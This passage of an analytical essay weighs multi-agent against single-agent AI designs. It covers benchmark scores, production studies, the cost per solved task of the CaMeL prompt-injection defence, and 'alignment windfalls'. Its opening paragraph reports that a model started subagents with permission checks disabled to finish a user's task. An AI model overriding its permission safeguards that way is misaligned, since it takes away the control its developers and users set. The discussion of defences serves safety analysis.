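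Subagents also provide little protection if the agent that starts them can change their permissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports cases in which Mythos 5.1 started subagents with permission checks disabled while trying to finish the user's task. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. A developer who relies on subagent permissions should therefore enforce them where the orchestrator can't change them.

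### Single agents and teams with 2026 models

Anthropic has published scores for both designs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The first row comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the others come from R&D World (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Single agent | Team | Gain in points | Fewer failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
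| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | 44% |

All three single agents scored far above Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold, but the teams scored higher, and the gain was largest with the strongest model. Xin Liu, one of Kim's co-authors, told VentureBeat that teams should keep helping on tasks that divide naturally, no matter how capable the model is. These scores support that view, though they cover only one benchmark and one company's models.

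According to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, Anthropic found that the teams also offered a better trade-off between score and waiting time than single agents did. A comparison at equal token counts would not show this advantage, because agents that search in parallel can finish sooner even if they use more tokens in total.

Web research may be unusually easy to divide. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that teams offer large gains only when subtasks need little shared context. It says that most economically relevant tasks probably meet this condition, but that the actual share is an open problem. BrowseComp also involves public information and no consequential actions, so a team can do well on it without the restrictions a safety-minded design would add.

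### What production teams build

The best evidence on ordinary companies is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users and surveyed developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use, although many survey questions had far fewer answers. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks. The data is from April to November 2025, and developers may give today's more capable models more freedom.

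These agents had little autonomy. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each part but can't change the overall plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment.

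Several teams also restricted what their agents could do. One agent investigates technical incidents and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Another has only the permissions of the person using it. Pan and colleagues conclude that companies deliberately accept less capable agents to keep more control over them.

The companies mostly did this for reliability. The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and relied on measures such as read-only access for security as well. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 3% for governance. A fixed sequence of steps can also run in a single context, so these figures don't show how many of the systems were modular.

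Time and running costs seem to matter less than one might expect. About two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background. A modular system's extra time would be a serious problem mainly for products such as voice assistants, which have to keep up with a conversation. Teams that chose the most powerful models considered their running cost negligible next to the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time the models save.

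Development may be the larger cost. Some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke workflows built around the old models' behaviour. A system with many components probably has more prompts and handoffs to retest after each upgrade, which would increase development costs.

### Teams of small models

A developer might offset the cost of running several agents by using cheaper models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested this on tasks that rely heavily on tools. An orchestrator directed a few specialised subagents that could communicate only in limited ways. These teams consistently beat single agents that used much larger models, even when the larger models had direct access to the tools.

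The result depended mostly on the orchestrator. Letting it reason before acting produced the largest gains, while letting the subagents reason helped little or made the team perform worse. This agrees with Cognition's experience with SWE-1.5, where the weaker model was in charge and limited quality. A developer who wants to save money should probably cut spending on the subagents first.

VentureBeat drew the opposite advice for this kind of task from Kim and colleagues' study. It recommended single agents for jobs with more than about ten tools, because teams were two to six times less efficient. Specialisation may explain the difference, since every agent in the study had the same tools and dividing the work didn't simplify any agent's choice of tool. If so, giving each component only the tools it needs could improve performance as well as safety.

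The small-model result may not hold generally, since Fu and colleagues' Qwen3-32B teams all did worse than a single agent on research tasks. Comparing teams of small models with large single agents also changes model size and the number of agents together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from splitting the work. This matters less to a buyer, who is often choosing between a cheap team and an expensive single agent.

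### The cost of each solved task

The simplest way to compare designs is by cost per solved task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A design that costs more per attempt can still cost less per solved task if it succeeds more often.

On Jwalapuram and colleagues' investor problems, the researchers' hand-designed team cost $554.82 to run and solved 96.5%. The majority vote cost $478.40 and solved 57.0%. The team cost 16% more in total but about 31% less per solved problem. These figures exclude the time experts spent designing the team, which a company would recover only if it had many problems of the same kind.

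Security restrictions usually raise both costs and failures. CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo, for example, was 77%, compared with 84% without the defence. If CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many tokens per task, and cost is proportional to tokens, the cost per solved task rises by a factor of

2.82 × 84 / 77 ≈ 3.1

Almost all of this increase comes from the tokens. The lower success rate alone would raise the cost by only 9%.

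Falling prices could soon offset the restricted design's 3.1-fold cost increase. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset the increase in log 3.1 / log 13 = 0.44 years, or a little over five months. But competitors would benefit from the same price cuts, so the restricted design would still cost 3.1 times as much as theirs.

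As prices fall, the difference in cost between an undefended agent and CaMeL shrinks even though the ratio stays the same, and for many developers the difference matters more. If an undefended agent costs 10 cents per task, CaMeL costs about 28 cents. A year later, after a 13-fold price cut, they would cost about 0.8 and 2.2 cents. Few customers would choose a supplier because of a 1.4-cent difference if each task saves them several minutes of work.

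Failures don't become cheaper in the same way. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time on each task the agent fails, CaMeL's 7 extra failures per 100 tasks add 35 cents to the average cost of a task. That is about twice the current cost of the extra tokens, and would be 25 times their cost after a year of price cuts. For a developer whose failures are expensive, the lower success rate therefore matters more than the token overhead.

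At today's prices in this example, CaMeL adds roughly 53 cents to the cost of each task, with 18 cents from tokens and 35 cents from failures. It would pay for itself if it prevented one $530 loss in every 1,000 tasks. That seems plausible for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can make payments, but not for one that summarises public web pages.

### Alignment windfalls

Some safer designs may pay for themselves by making the product better. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, calls such a design an *alignment windfall*. It defines this as an investment that a company expects to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months and to help align advanced AI.

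Elicit's main example is its own research assistant, which is based on factored cognition. It divides a research task into a sequence of steps modelled on systematic reviews, which scientists use to summarise evidence. Its users' reputations depend on the results, so they have little use for an answer that merely sounds plausible. Elicit argues that in this market, building a transparent system is the same work as building a valuable product.

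Elicit accepts that companies, especially startups, look for whatever makes money and treat a safety tax as an inefficiency to remove. It concludes that people who want safer AI should look for windfalls and tell companies about them. They can also try to create new ones, for example through regulation that makes unsafe designs more expensive. Public concern might help too, as it did when Volvo built its brand on car safety.

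Competition could still favour the less restricted system, because customers can easily see that a rival's agent finishes more tasks but rarely notice an attack that a restriction prevented. The step-by-step process's accuracy advantage may also be temporary. CSET's history of AI systems suggests that a single model might become as accurate, in which case only customers who value the visible steps for their own sake would keep paying for them.

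The windfall is also more plausible for some parts of a modular design than for others. Visible steps and extra checks improve the product directly. Cognition says that one feature greatly increased its spending on tokens, but that its code now has so many fewer bugs that it can't go back. Hiding information from a component gives the user no comparable benefit in ordinary use, and the security benchmarks suggest that it often makes the agent worse. However, Pan and colleagues found particularly restricted workflows in products for outside customers, where mistakes can lose money and trust. Limits on what an agent can do may help make it acceptable to these buyers.

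### Choices and refusals

These sources show what developers chose, but they contain almost no direct evidence of what they would refuse. Anthropic and Cognition both accepted heavy token use in return for better results. Many of the companies in Pan and colleagues' study gave their agents less autonomy to make them more reliable. Neither choice shows how much performance a company would give up for safety alone, and the study didn't measure how much the restrictions reduced the agents' capability.

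The survey also covers only systems that reached users, so it would miss any product that a company abandoned because a restricted design made it perform too badly. The closest evidence of such losses comes from the interviews. Five of the teams had to limit what their agents could do, or where they could use them, to meet the security and compliance requirements of existing systems, though all five still went ahead.

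Anthropic's account of teams that spent months on multi-agent systems comes closest to an example of developers rejecting a modular design. But these teams seem to have wanted better performance, and a single agent gave them the same results with less complexity. Developers who had divided the work among several agents for safety would have had a reason to keep it that way.

The claim that developers would refuse a high safety tax is therefore an inference from competition, as is Leike's suggestion that even 10% might be too much. Prices for leading models suggest customers don't always choose the cheapest one. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 (an average of $2.03 per task), Claude Fable 5 ($2.75) and GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.54) scored within two points of one another on a general index of AI ability. Fable 5 cost 79% more than GPT-5.6 Sol for almost the same score. Since the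 models differ in ways the index doesn't capture, this shows only that products with very different running costs can be on sale at the same time.
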